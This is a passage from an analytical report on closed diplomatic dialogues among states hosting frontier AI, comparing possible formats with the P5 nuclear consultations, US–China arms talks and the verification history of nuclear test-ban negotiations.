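# Restricted dialogues among states that host frontier AI development: format, agenda and verification

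## What a restricted dialogue is and which states host frontier AI

A restricted dialogue is a recurring, closed consultation among a few governments that choose one another for what they possess and accept no duty to reach a binding agreement. Rival powers have used the form mainly to discuss weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have consulted this way since 2009 in the P5 Process, and Cold War navies met to review near-collisions at sea. American and Chinese officials held closed talks on artificial intelligence in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House announced a bilateral dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

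Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models at very large computing sites. A host state is one with legal authority over those companies or sites. Whether host states could sustain a dialogue of their own depends partly on which states qualify, and that changes with the test used.

### Neighbouring forms

A treaty negotiation aims to produce a text and ends when the parties sign it or give up. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Participants in a restricted dialogue can meet for years without drafting anything, and that alone does not mean the dialogue has failed.

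A hotline, or crisis channel, carries urgent messages and has no agenda. The White House announced a channel for AI incidents alongside the dialogue with China, and the American broadcaster VOA described the channel as a hotline. Officials could use the dialogue to agree on what counts as an incident worth reporting, and would then use the channel to report one.

Leaders' summits have great authority but very little time. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, leaders adopted nine declarations and discussed AI with company executives over a working lunch. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a universal forum rather than a restricted dialogue. Its first session, held in Geneva that July, included all 193 member states as well as companies, academics and civil society.

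Track 2 talks are unofficial meetings of experts who cannot commit a government. Track 1.5 talks also include officials, who attend in a private capacity. Tanner and colleagues wrote their briefing for the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which met in July 2026 under the Chatham House rule. Under that rule, participants may repeat what they heard but may not name the speaker.

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors and AI, is also easy to confuse with a restricted dialogue because it is small. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, and its members join because they are aligned with Washington. Governments qualify for a restricted dialogue by hosting frontier AI development, so the participants may well include adversaries.

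### Why rivals meet in small groups

The best-known argument for small groups comes from Moisés Naím, then editor of *Foreign Policy*, who proposed in 2009 to bring together the "smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a problem. He called this minilateralism. His example was trade. The G20 accounted for about 85 per cent of international trade, he wrote in a passage that Opinio Juris reprinted in *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), so a deal among its members would achieve most of what a deal among nearly 200 states would.

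AI computing power is concentrated in fewer countries than trade. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI, cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Two governments would therefore cover about 90 per cent, more than the share of trade that Naím attributed to the G20. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Their combined share of 82 per cent is lower, but still close to the G20's share of trade.

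Smaller groups also have fewer potential vetoes. Suppose each government can block a proposal and accepts it with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the rest. Two governments would then both accept 81 per cent of the time (0.9²), five would all accept 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and 193 would all accept less than two times in a billion. The independence assumption is crude, since states follow their allies and many have no stake in a given clause. UN bodies also often decide by majority. But the World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026) lists consensus-driven decisions among the marks of universal institutions, and even a dialogue that drafts no treaty needs its members to agree on dates, subjects and any public statement.

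A restricted dialogue also allows more candour, because an official can admit to an accident or a gap in safeguards more easily before one counterpart than before 193 delegations and the press. Some participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI found the Geneva discussion abstract and high-level, as one might expect of a meeting that size. Their complaint is at most weak evidence that smaller talks are more candid, because closed talks can be just as empty and outsiders are less likely to find out.

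The format that brings these advantages also harms those it excludes. The Carnegie Council (2013) gave the example of climate talks, from which minilateralists would exclude the Maldives because it lacks geostrategic power. In AI, the excluded have a distinct interest in capacity-building. During the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank it first, while most other groups put safety first. Two or three states that already have the capacity would have little reason to raise the matter among themselves.

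Defenders of small groups reply, in the Carnegie Council's summary, that an undemocratic deal is better than no deal. This reply is weaker for a restricted dialogue than for a negotiation, because the members of a dialogue have not promised a deal, so outsiders may lose their voice and get nothing in return. But two governments that only warn each other about accidents impose little on anyone else. The objection to excluding outsiders becomes stronger as the talks move from warnings towards rules that outsiders will have to live with.

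Restricted dialogues also raise concerns about legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of “Minilateralism”* credits small groups with speed, flexibility and room for experiment, but warns that careless use could weaken indispensable international organisations. For nuclear weapons, the University of Stirling's *Minilateralism, effective multilateralism and the global nuclear order* ties the success of small groups to their links with wider institutions and to whether others see those institutions as legitimate. China appears to want both small-group talks and wider institutions. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a foreign ministry spokesman praises the talks with Washington and, in the same answer, asks for a central role for the United Nations.

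### Six questions for comparing cases

A nuclear consultation, a naval review and an AI dialogue have little in common on the surface. Six questions make them comparable.

1. **Who sits at the table?** This covers the states, the ministries they send, the rank of the officials, and whether companies or scientists join them.
2. **How often do they meet, and with what staff?** Frequency on paper can mislead. The UN's Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one further session, in May 2027, while the scientific panel that informs it has three years.
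3. **What do they discuss?** The subjects they agree to leave out belong to the answer too.
4. **What comes out?** Possible results run from nothing on paper, through a shared vocabulary or a practice of advance notice, to a numerical limit.
5. **How does anyone check it?** A promise about conduct behind closed doors needs evidence, and someone both sides trust to judge it.
6. **What happens when relations turn bad?** Governments may keep talking, or they may suspend the talks over an unrelated quarrel, a practice known as linkage.

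The first two questions concern format, the third concerns the agenda, and the fifth concerns verification. The last question deserves as much attention as the others, because a dialogue between rivals is most useful when one of them is most tempted to walk out.

### Three tests for a host state

The definition of a host state rests on two principles of international law. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over conduct on its soil, and the nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies, even abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) measured how far the two diverge by recording the nationality of the operators of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of total investment value, and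 56 per cent among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies ran 8 per cent of all the projects, which made up 5 per cent of total investment value.

The true American share may be higher. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36 per cent of the value, and American firms account for about three-quarters of the rest. But investment is only a proxy for computing power, the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, and public information about Chinese projects is thin. The paper also points out that jurisdiction is weaker than control, because several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same building, and which one prevails depends on enforcement power and the company's cooperation.

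Identifying host states by where developers are legally based gives the shortest list. Dror Poleg sorted the models in Epoch AI's database by their developers' countries and found in August 2026 that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

**The location of computing sites** gives a longer list of states. Euronews (2026) reported 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, but that count gives a bank's server hall the same weight as a giant AI campus. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI sites, and the five largest are all American, though its coverage of the rest of the world is incomplete. This test also adds Malaysia, which has large sites in Johor but no leading developer. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) separates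 a "Compute North", with enough infrastructure to develop AI, from a "Compute South" that can mainly run finished models. Only the Compute North fits a definition based on producing frontier models.

**Control of chip supply** gives a third list of states. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes. The United States controls key chokepoints further along the chain and, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), could block chips for foreign projects it found threatening. Taken literally, this criterion would include Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state, before France or Britain.

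Chip supply is better treated as a source of leverage than as a criterion for counting a state as a host. A supplier can slow what another country builds next year, but selling the chips does not give it the right to inspect or halt a training run already under way there unless the terms of sale include that right.

### Five cases

| | Developer's legal home | Large AI sites | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
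| United States | Most frontier developers | The five largest known | Controls key chokepoints |
| China | Leading open-weight developers, some months behind | Operational, much smaller | Own chips in limited volume |
| United Kingdom | Important laboratories, partly foreign-owned | Many data centres, none among the five largest | Depends on others |
| France | One leading developer, Mistral | Large campus planned | Depends on others |
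| Gulf states | None at the frontier | Large campus under construction | Depends on American licences |

The United States passes every test. Its reach extends beyond its borders because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

China passes the first two tests, though it appears to lag the frontier. Its best-known models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's general capability index, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from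 the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open-weight model. These gaps are an imperfect measure of China's position, because Chinese developers also keep some models closed and other countries publish open ones.

Defining "frontier" to include models up to about seven months behind the best one makes China a host alongside the United States, which would otherwise be the only host and have no counterpart for a dialogue. There is also a practical reason to include China. A dialogue that met every January and July would have time for roughly one session after a new cyber capability appeared in a closed American model and before it reached a model that anyone can download. Once that model is available for download, neither host state has much authority over who uses it.

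Hardware is China's weakness. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common unit for AI computing power), against 1,475,000 at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total through 2025. China still has jurisdiction over all the chips in its data centres, including smuggled ones, which are harder for outsiders to count than domestic ones.

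Britain hosts frontier AI in a weaker sense. London, Cambridge and other cities have AI firms and research clusters, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British regulators can question DeepMind's researchers there, but its parent, the American company Alphabet, and much of Alphabet's computing power are under American authority.

France has the opposite arrangement, with a developer of its own but little of the scale. A policy brief from the European think tank interface counts Mistral as Europe's only leading AI laboratory and places most frontier laboratories in the United States. Several parties would have claims to control over the planned 1.4-gigawatt French campus, since BeBeez lists as partners the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX, the American chip company Nvidia and Mistral itself. France would clearly have territorial authority over the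 site, but the evidence so far suggests that models trained there would not reach the frontier.

The Gulf states are the hardest case for the definition. Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, will probably hold chips that the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects more than 2 million H100-equivalents there by early 2028, more than Colossus 2 has today. In late November 2026 the page still listed no operating capacity, though its newest satellite image was a year old. The first 200 megawatts were due by the end of the year. Everything after the first gigawatt was still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The article also relayed a Reuters report that planners were splitting the wider 5-gigawatt scheme into smaller, better-defended sites. Iranian strikes had damaged two Amazon data centres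 in the country in March 2026.

If OpenAI trains frontier models at the finished site, the United Arab Emirates will meet the definition only because the site is on its territory. Its authority would still be narrow, because the developer is American and the chips arrive under American export agreements. Officials in Abu Dhabi also might not know what the chips were being used for, because a user can reach AI chips remotely from anywhere, as the researcher Lennart Heim observed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. On the evidence of late 2026, only the United States and China have authority over both a developer near the frontier and the sites it needs. The other three states could each contribute to a dialogue, but none could promise on its own authority that a frontier training run would stop.

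## What the five nuclear powers' consultations have produced

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested a device before 1967, so nuclear diplomats do not have to argue about which states qualify for their talks. The five that meet the definition are the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They are called the P5 because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but take no part in the P5 Process.

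Article VI of the treaty obliges its members to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. States without nuclear weapons press the five on this duty at review conferences, which take place about every five years. The P5 Process began partly in response to that pressure.

### The British offer and the London conference

In February 2008 Des Browne, then Britain's defence secretary, offered to host a conference of the five countries' nuclear laboratories on verifying disarmament. Chandley (2015) quotes his hope that "working together to solve some of these difficult technical issues" would build confidence. The timing was favourable. As the Arms Control Association's *The Art of the Possible* recounts, President Sarkozy announced new transparency measures for France's nuclear forces that year, and in 2009 President Obama committed the United States to work towards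 a world without nuclear weapons.

The conference met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009 with a much wider agenda than Browne had proposed. The five discussed verification as well as their nuclear doctrines, definitions of nuclear terms and responses to nuclear accidents, according to the joint statement in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

According to Hoell (2019), the founders wanted to convince states without nuclear weapons that the five took their treaty obligations seriously. They also hoped for concrete confidence-building measures that would make disarmament easier later.

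### Chairs, experts and secrecy

The five states take turns chairing the process, each for roughly a year. Russia held the chair in 2023 and 2024, China followed, Britain took over in September 2025, and France has it now. The chair, also known as the coordinator, convenes the meetings and has some freedom to shape them. During its 2019–20 term, Britain reported more openly on the talks and brought in some outside governments and civil society groups, according to the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020).

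Expert groups do the detailed work. China led one on terminology, France led the work on a common format for national reports, and technical specialists met to discuss the nuclear test ban. The joint statements of 2009 to 2015 set up no secretariat. Sputnik's *Five Nuclear Powers May Hold Expert Meeting in NYC* (2026) describes the group as an informal association and cites the Russian envoy, Andrey Belousov, as saying that members settle the arrangements and content of each meeting immediately beforehand.

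Undersecretaries or deputy ministers attend some sessions and technical experts attend others, but heads of state never have, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Sessions are infrequent, averaging one every six months. Public records point to six between February 2024 and October 2026: one each in Riyadh, Geneva and Dubai in 2024, two under the British chair in late 2025, and one in New York in October 2026. There may have been more, since the New York meeting became known only because diplomats spoke about it anonymously.

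The five publish no minutes, and over time they have told the public less. Their conferences from 2009 to 2016 ended with joint statements, some several pages long. After the Dubai meeting in December 2024, China published five sentences about it. A month after the New York meeting, none of the five governments had described its content or results.

The secrecy was supposed to give officials and scientists a safe space, according to BASIC's *Can the P5 process deliver on disarmament?*, but it also left outsiders with the impression of a "cosy club".

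### The glossary, the reports and the doctrine talks

The consultations' best-known product is a glossary of nuclear terms. Rivals can misread each other when a word has no exact counterpart in the other language. For example, *weishe*, the usual Chinese translation of "deterrence", can also cover threats meant to force an adversary to act. The five powers discussed sharing definitions in 2009, set up a working group in 2011, agreed on its work plan under Chinese leadership in 2012, and published the first edition in 2015.

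The five powers took six years to produce their glossary, a long time for a list of definitions. In September 2016 they described it, together with their other joint work, as a sound foundation for further cooperation. According to Hoell, the process then paused in 2017 and 2018 and resumed when China convened a conference in 2019. The glossary may have made individual conversations easier, but no government has publicly identified a misunderstanding that it prevented.

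Under their reporting framework, the five nuclear powers use common headings for the national reports they submit to other NPT members. They agreed on the framework by 2014 and showed one another their reports that April. It has been useful at least once, when Britain disclosed in its report to the 2026 review conference that it had convened two meetings as chair. But each government decides what to put under each heading, and nobody audits the reports.

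Test-ban experts came closest to practical cooperation. All five governments contributed equipment and staff to a 2014 exercise in Jordan that rehearsed on-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force. The five also shared their experience of verification. American and Russian officials briefed the others on New START, their bilateral arms treaty, and Britain presented research it had done with Norway. These lessons came from other arrangements and gave the five no way to check a promise one member had made to the rest.

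The five have discussed nuclear doctrine, meaning a state's account of when and why it would use nuclear weapons, throughout the process, including in Beijing in 2014, in Dubai in 2024 and under the British chair in 2025. China described the Dubai discussion as candid. Such exchanges could correct a dangerous misreading privately, so the lack of public results does not prove that they failed. But they have not produced a common position. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China proposed that all five adopt its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, an idea that critics consider unenforceable.

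The agenda has changed very little. In 2011 the five called for the test-ban treaty to enter into force swiftly and for immediate negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that weapons need. In April 2026 the French foreign minister listed the test-ban treaty and a moratorium on fissile material among the subjects for France's year as chair. After the first five years, *The P5 Nuclear Dialogue*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the five "have learned to talk" but "are still crawling". It also found that most states without nuclear weapons had grown more sceptical over time, so the first of the process's two original ambitions was already failing.

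### The statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five states jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had adopted in 1985. The five leaders issued the statement without meeting, but their names gave it more authority than anything the officials had produced. They also reaffirmed that they were not aiming their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state. Nobody could check that assurance, because outsiders cannot see a missile's target settings and crews can change them quickly.

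Russia invaded Ukraine fifty-two days later, on 24 February. Within three days, President Putin had ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not breach the wording of the five powers' joint statement, which contains no promise about conventional war. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon there, but fear of retaliation would be enough to explain that restraint, and the statement's own effect cannot be isolated. The order to raise Russia's nuclear alert level is better evidence of the statement's limits. Russia had just agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war, yet it was using the danger of one to deter other countries from helping Ukraine. The statement did not cover threats or alert levels, and it set up no meeting at which the other four powers could have demanded an explanation.

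### The 2026 review conference

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of an outcome document but decided not to put the last one forward because he saw no consensus. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

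The most visible dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on naming Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected the reference and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet called the sentence a very important reason for the impasse but said delegates had difficulties with more than one section.

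The five did little to rescue the conference. Sethi and Samudra (2026) observe that in the past the nuclear-weapon states could smooth over differences by presenting a united front and bringing their allies with them. In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement, but this time the five were divided among themselves, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

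They did share an interest in keeping their own obligations vague. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* accuses the five of methodically forcing out every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations. The Association campaigns for arms control and is not neutral, but the drafts did become weaker. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that a direct call on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START was removed before the final version.

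An earlier NPT review conference shows how little a joint position can bind the five. In February 2015 they declared full support for efforts to convene a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. About three months later, the United States blocked the outcome of that year's NPT review over a proposal to convene one. It objected to the proposal's terms, on which the five had no agreed position.

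Russia expected experts from the five powers to meet on the margins of the 2026 conference. Two days before it opened, Belousov said that coordination was under way but incomplete. The confirmed meeting took place in the week of 5 October, beside a session of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The conference, where the five might have presented a common position, had ended more than four months earlier.

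### Washington and Beijing in 2023 and 2024

American and Chinese officials held two-party talks in November 2023, which Beijing called consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. The American side asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to take steps to reduce strategic risks, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis published by the European Council on Foreign Relations. The talks reportedly made little progress, and China suspended them in 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

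China clearly linked the consultation to Taiwan, though Taiwan may not have been its only motive. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals. A state that regards secrecy as protection for its smaller force has little reason to stay in a consultation where the other side mainly asks for information. China lost almost nothing by suspending the consultation, and doing so sent the United States a signal about Taiwan.

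The two governments later resumed talking. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2026 that the Trump administration had been quietly discussing with Beijing both China's growing arsenal and an American allegation that China had conducted a small nuclear test in June 2020. CNN then reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association on 9 October that China had made no such proposal. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because there is no agreed public record.

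### The Shenzhen declaration

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met for about 70 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting of the leaders of the largest nuclear powers. In a declaration, they repeated the sentence about nuclear war and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". According to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, the declaration set no deadline or negotiating format and contained no commitment to a new treaty. It also included no limits on weapons and no means of verification. Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), which published the text in Greek, pointed out that it did not mention AI.

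China had consistently refused arms control negotiations with Washington and Moscow together, but by signing the declaration it accepted a dedicated three-way format for talks on nuclear risk. Xi also suggested mechanisms for communication and for preventing and managing crises, but the declaration contains no agreement to create them, according to an analysis summarised in Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*. On 3 December China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, praised the summit as a new model for relations among major powers. He gave no date for nuclear talks in the remarks TASS reported.

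The question of who takes part could delay the follow-up. The declaration does not call for Britain and France to join, but Russian officials have repeatedly said that they expect both countries to be included in any new comprehensive arms control agreement with the United States. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* explains that Moscow sees the United States, Britain and France as a single nuclear alliance within NATO. Anton Grishanov of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy argues in Inforos' *Диалог по стратегической стабильности между Россией, США и КНР будут продолжен* (2026) that Russia, the United States and China can make progress on non-proliferation by themselves, but that other subjects will require more participants, including Britain and France.

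Britain and France have historically resisted such talks outside the P5 Process, mainly because their arsenals are small, according to ECFR. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian, which left about 1,200 among the other seven. European governments also have reason to fear that the United States would make concessions on Ukraine in exchange for Russian cooperation.

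The ECFR analysis nevertheless recommends that Britain and France join modest measures such as advance notice of missile launches. It argues that joining would require little of them, since they already give such notice voluntarily, and might help persuade China. Neither government has adopted this view. The countries' positions are hard to reconcile, because Russia wants Britain and France included in any comprehensive arrangement, while Britain, France and China each cite the larger arsenals of others as a reason for holding back.

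### Six questions, three formats

| | P5 Process | American–Chinese consultation | Shenzhen declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits at the table? | Five states; officials up to deputy minister | Two states; official delegations | Three leaders; rank of later talks open |
| How often, with what staff? | Irregularly; rotating chair, no secretariat | November 2023, then suspended | One summit; no date for the dialogue |
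| What do they discuss? | Doctrine, risk, the test ban, NPT business | Transparency and strategic risk | Nuclear risk and proliferation, undefined |
| What comes out? | Glossary, reporting framework, leaders' statement | Little reported progress | A promise to talk |
| How does anyone check it? | Each state reports on itself | No agreed method | No agreed method |
| What happens when relations turn bad? | Paused in 2017–18; met during the Ukraine war | China suspended it over Taiwan | Untested |

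None of the three formats connects officials' discussions to leaders' decisions, which matters more here than the lack of binding limits. P5 officials have had years to discuss doctrine but cannot change it. The leaders who issued the 2022 statement and the Shenzhen declaration could change it, but they assigned no staff and set no timetable to turn their words into instructions.

None of them has an agreed source of evidence either. This matters little for a glossary, which anyone can read, but it matters a great deal for a claim about where missiles point or whether a country has tested a weapon. Even a voluntary cap on deployed missiles and bombers, which ECFR considers a more distant possibility for the three Shenzhen powers, could become unstable without formal verification.

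### Are habit and vocabulary results in themselves?

Defenders of the P5 Process can argue that critics judge it by the wrong standard. On this view, officials who meet regularly and share a vocabulary will handle a crisis better, which justifies the meetings even if no agreement follows. The founders set a higher standard, since they wanted concrete measures to prepare for disarmament. But the lower one is reasonable for a dialogue between rivals, and the record offers some ways to test whether the process meets it.

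There is fairly good evidence that the five powers have made a habit of meeting despite their disputes. In 2024 American, British and French officials attended meetings that Russia chaired, while their governments were arming Ukraine against it. China is a stronger example. That year it suspended its bilateral consultation with Washington because of a dispute over Taiwan, but it still took over the P5 chair and in December brought American officials to Dubai to discuss nuclear doctrine.

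The P5 Process paused in 2017 and 2018 after seven years of meetings, which suggests that habit alone does not sustain it. The rotating chair gives each government a turn at a prestigious role, and scheduled NPT meetings give the members occasions to gather. The process also requires less of China than the bilateral talks did, so it may survive because it rarely deals with interests that a member would walk out to protect.

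The case for a shared vocabulary is weaker, as the current dispute over nuclear testing shows. The United States alleges that China's test of June 2020 had a yield equivalent to 10 tons of conventional explosive and that Russia has tested in secret. Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated both charges at the United Nations on 8 October 2026, days after the P5 meeting. According to the Arms Control Association, he acknowledged that when the five negotiated the test-ban treaty in the 1990s, they all understood it to prohibit any test explosion that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

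The governments therefore agree on what counts as a nuclear test but still cannot settle whether one took place. Yeaw argued that the treaty's monitoring system cannot verify compliance with such a strict standard. Britain, France and the United States had proposed on 1 May that the five discuss better ways of detecting tests of any size, which would address the missing evidence. Several diplomats described Yeaw's presentation as confrontational, and the prospects for those talks remain uncertain.

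## How American–Soviet talks came to include limits and inspections

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union had no agreement to stop nuclear testing, but they sent scientists to Geneva to work out how each could detect the other's explosions. For the next thirty years, the two governments agreed mainly to limits that each could check from outside the other's territory. Inspectors from the two countries then began checking missiles on each other's territory.

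### The Geneva Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower proposed the meeting in April 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter, but accepted in May. According to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Moscow saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while Washington wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. Scientists led the American delegation, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

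The conference opened on 1 July with two days of argument about the agenda. Soviet delegates wanted a promise that testing would stop if the experts succeeded, but Western delegates insisted on a purely technical meeting. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA declassified in 1993, the Soviets asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and then gave way.

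The experts agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris could reveal explosions in the air, and that underwater sound could reveal those in the oceans. For explosions deep underground, only seismic waves give a first warning, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts knew one way to tell the two apart, by the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. Western scientists wanted a clear reading of this first motion from at least five stations.

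That requirement determined the size of the network. American physicists calculated that identifying explosions as small as one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of underground events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted his plan. It would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, and inspectors would have to visit those sites.

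The Soviet Union made larger concessions than the Americans had expected. It accepted 15 to 20 control posts on its territory, each with about 30 specialists, and occasional sampling flights with foreign observers on board. It also accepted the principle of inspecting suspicious sites. Scoville concluded that Moscow had no plan to cheat, since it had pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect very small tests. He predicted that it would openly abandon a test ban rather than risk being caught cheating. Events fitted that prediction three years later, in August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it was ending a voluntary pause in testing and began a huge series of tests that it had clearly been preparing for some time.

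The conference left open who would decide when to inspect. Western governments wanted every unidentified event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. Even so, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to begin formal test-ban negotiations based on the experts' report and to suspend American tests for a year from the start of those talks.

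### Why the 1963 treaty had no inspections

The experts had based their seismic conclusions on a single contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957. The American Hardtack II tests of October 1958 seemed to show that the planned network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, four times the agreed threshold. When American diplomats presented these findings in January 1959, the Soviets refused to consider them because the seismometers were not the model the experts had specified.

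The new estimates were also badly wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that the true number was close to zero. Only two of the eight underground Hardtack explosions had produced usable seismic data, and hardly anyone knew how signals varied with local geology.

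In 1960 Washington proposed banning all underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and Moscow accepted the threshold. American scientists converted magnitude *m* into yield *Y*, in kilotons, with the formula *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, which put the threshold at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the Nevada test site gave *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, or roughly 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet site the relation was *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, or only 2.5 kilotons. Neither delegation knew that, because of this difference in geology, the same threshold would have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American ones.

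American scientists also found a possible way to cheat. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American review panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. But a monitoring system has to account for deliberate evasion, which the 1958 conference had not discussed.

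The talks narrowed to a dispute over the number of inspections. In 1961 the United States asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and Khrushchev would accept two or three. The difference mattered because American researchers then expected 10 to 15 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union above the proposed threshold. If there were 12 and one was a secret test, three random inspections would reach the right site 25 per cent of the time and eight would reach it 67 per cent. Even at the right site, inspectors might have had to drill hundreds of feet for proof. The Soviet government saw each additional visit as another opportunity for espionage.

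In July 1963, a month after the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could monitor the others with its own instruments. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles and does not mention verification. It left the problem of underground tests unsolved, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 such tests over the next three decades.

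The 1958 conference gave both governments a common account of the detection problem, and the arguments that followed led Washington to raise its spending on seismology from about $0.7 million a year to some $18 million. By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as American officials had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. The negotiators often blurred the distinction Richards and Zavales draw between estimating how many tests a network would miss, which scientists can do, and deciding whether that number is acceptable, which is a political question.

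### Two channels for the SALT negotiations

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith led the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet one. Meanwhile, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was meeting privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Most of the American government, including Smith, did not know what the two men were negotiating.

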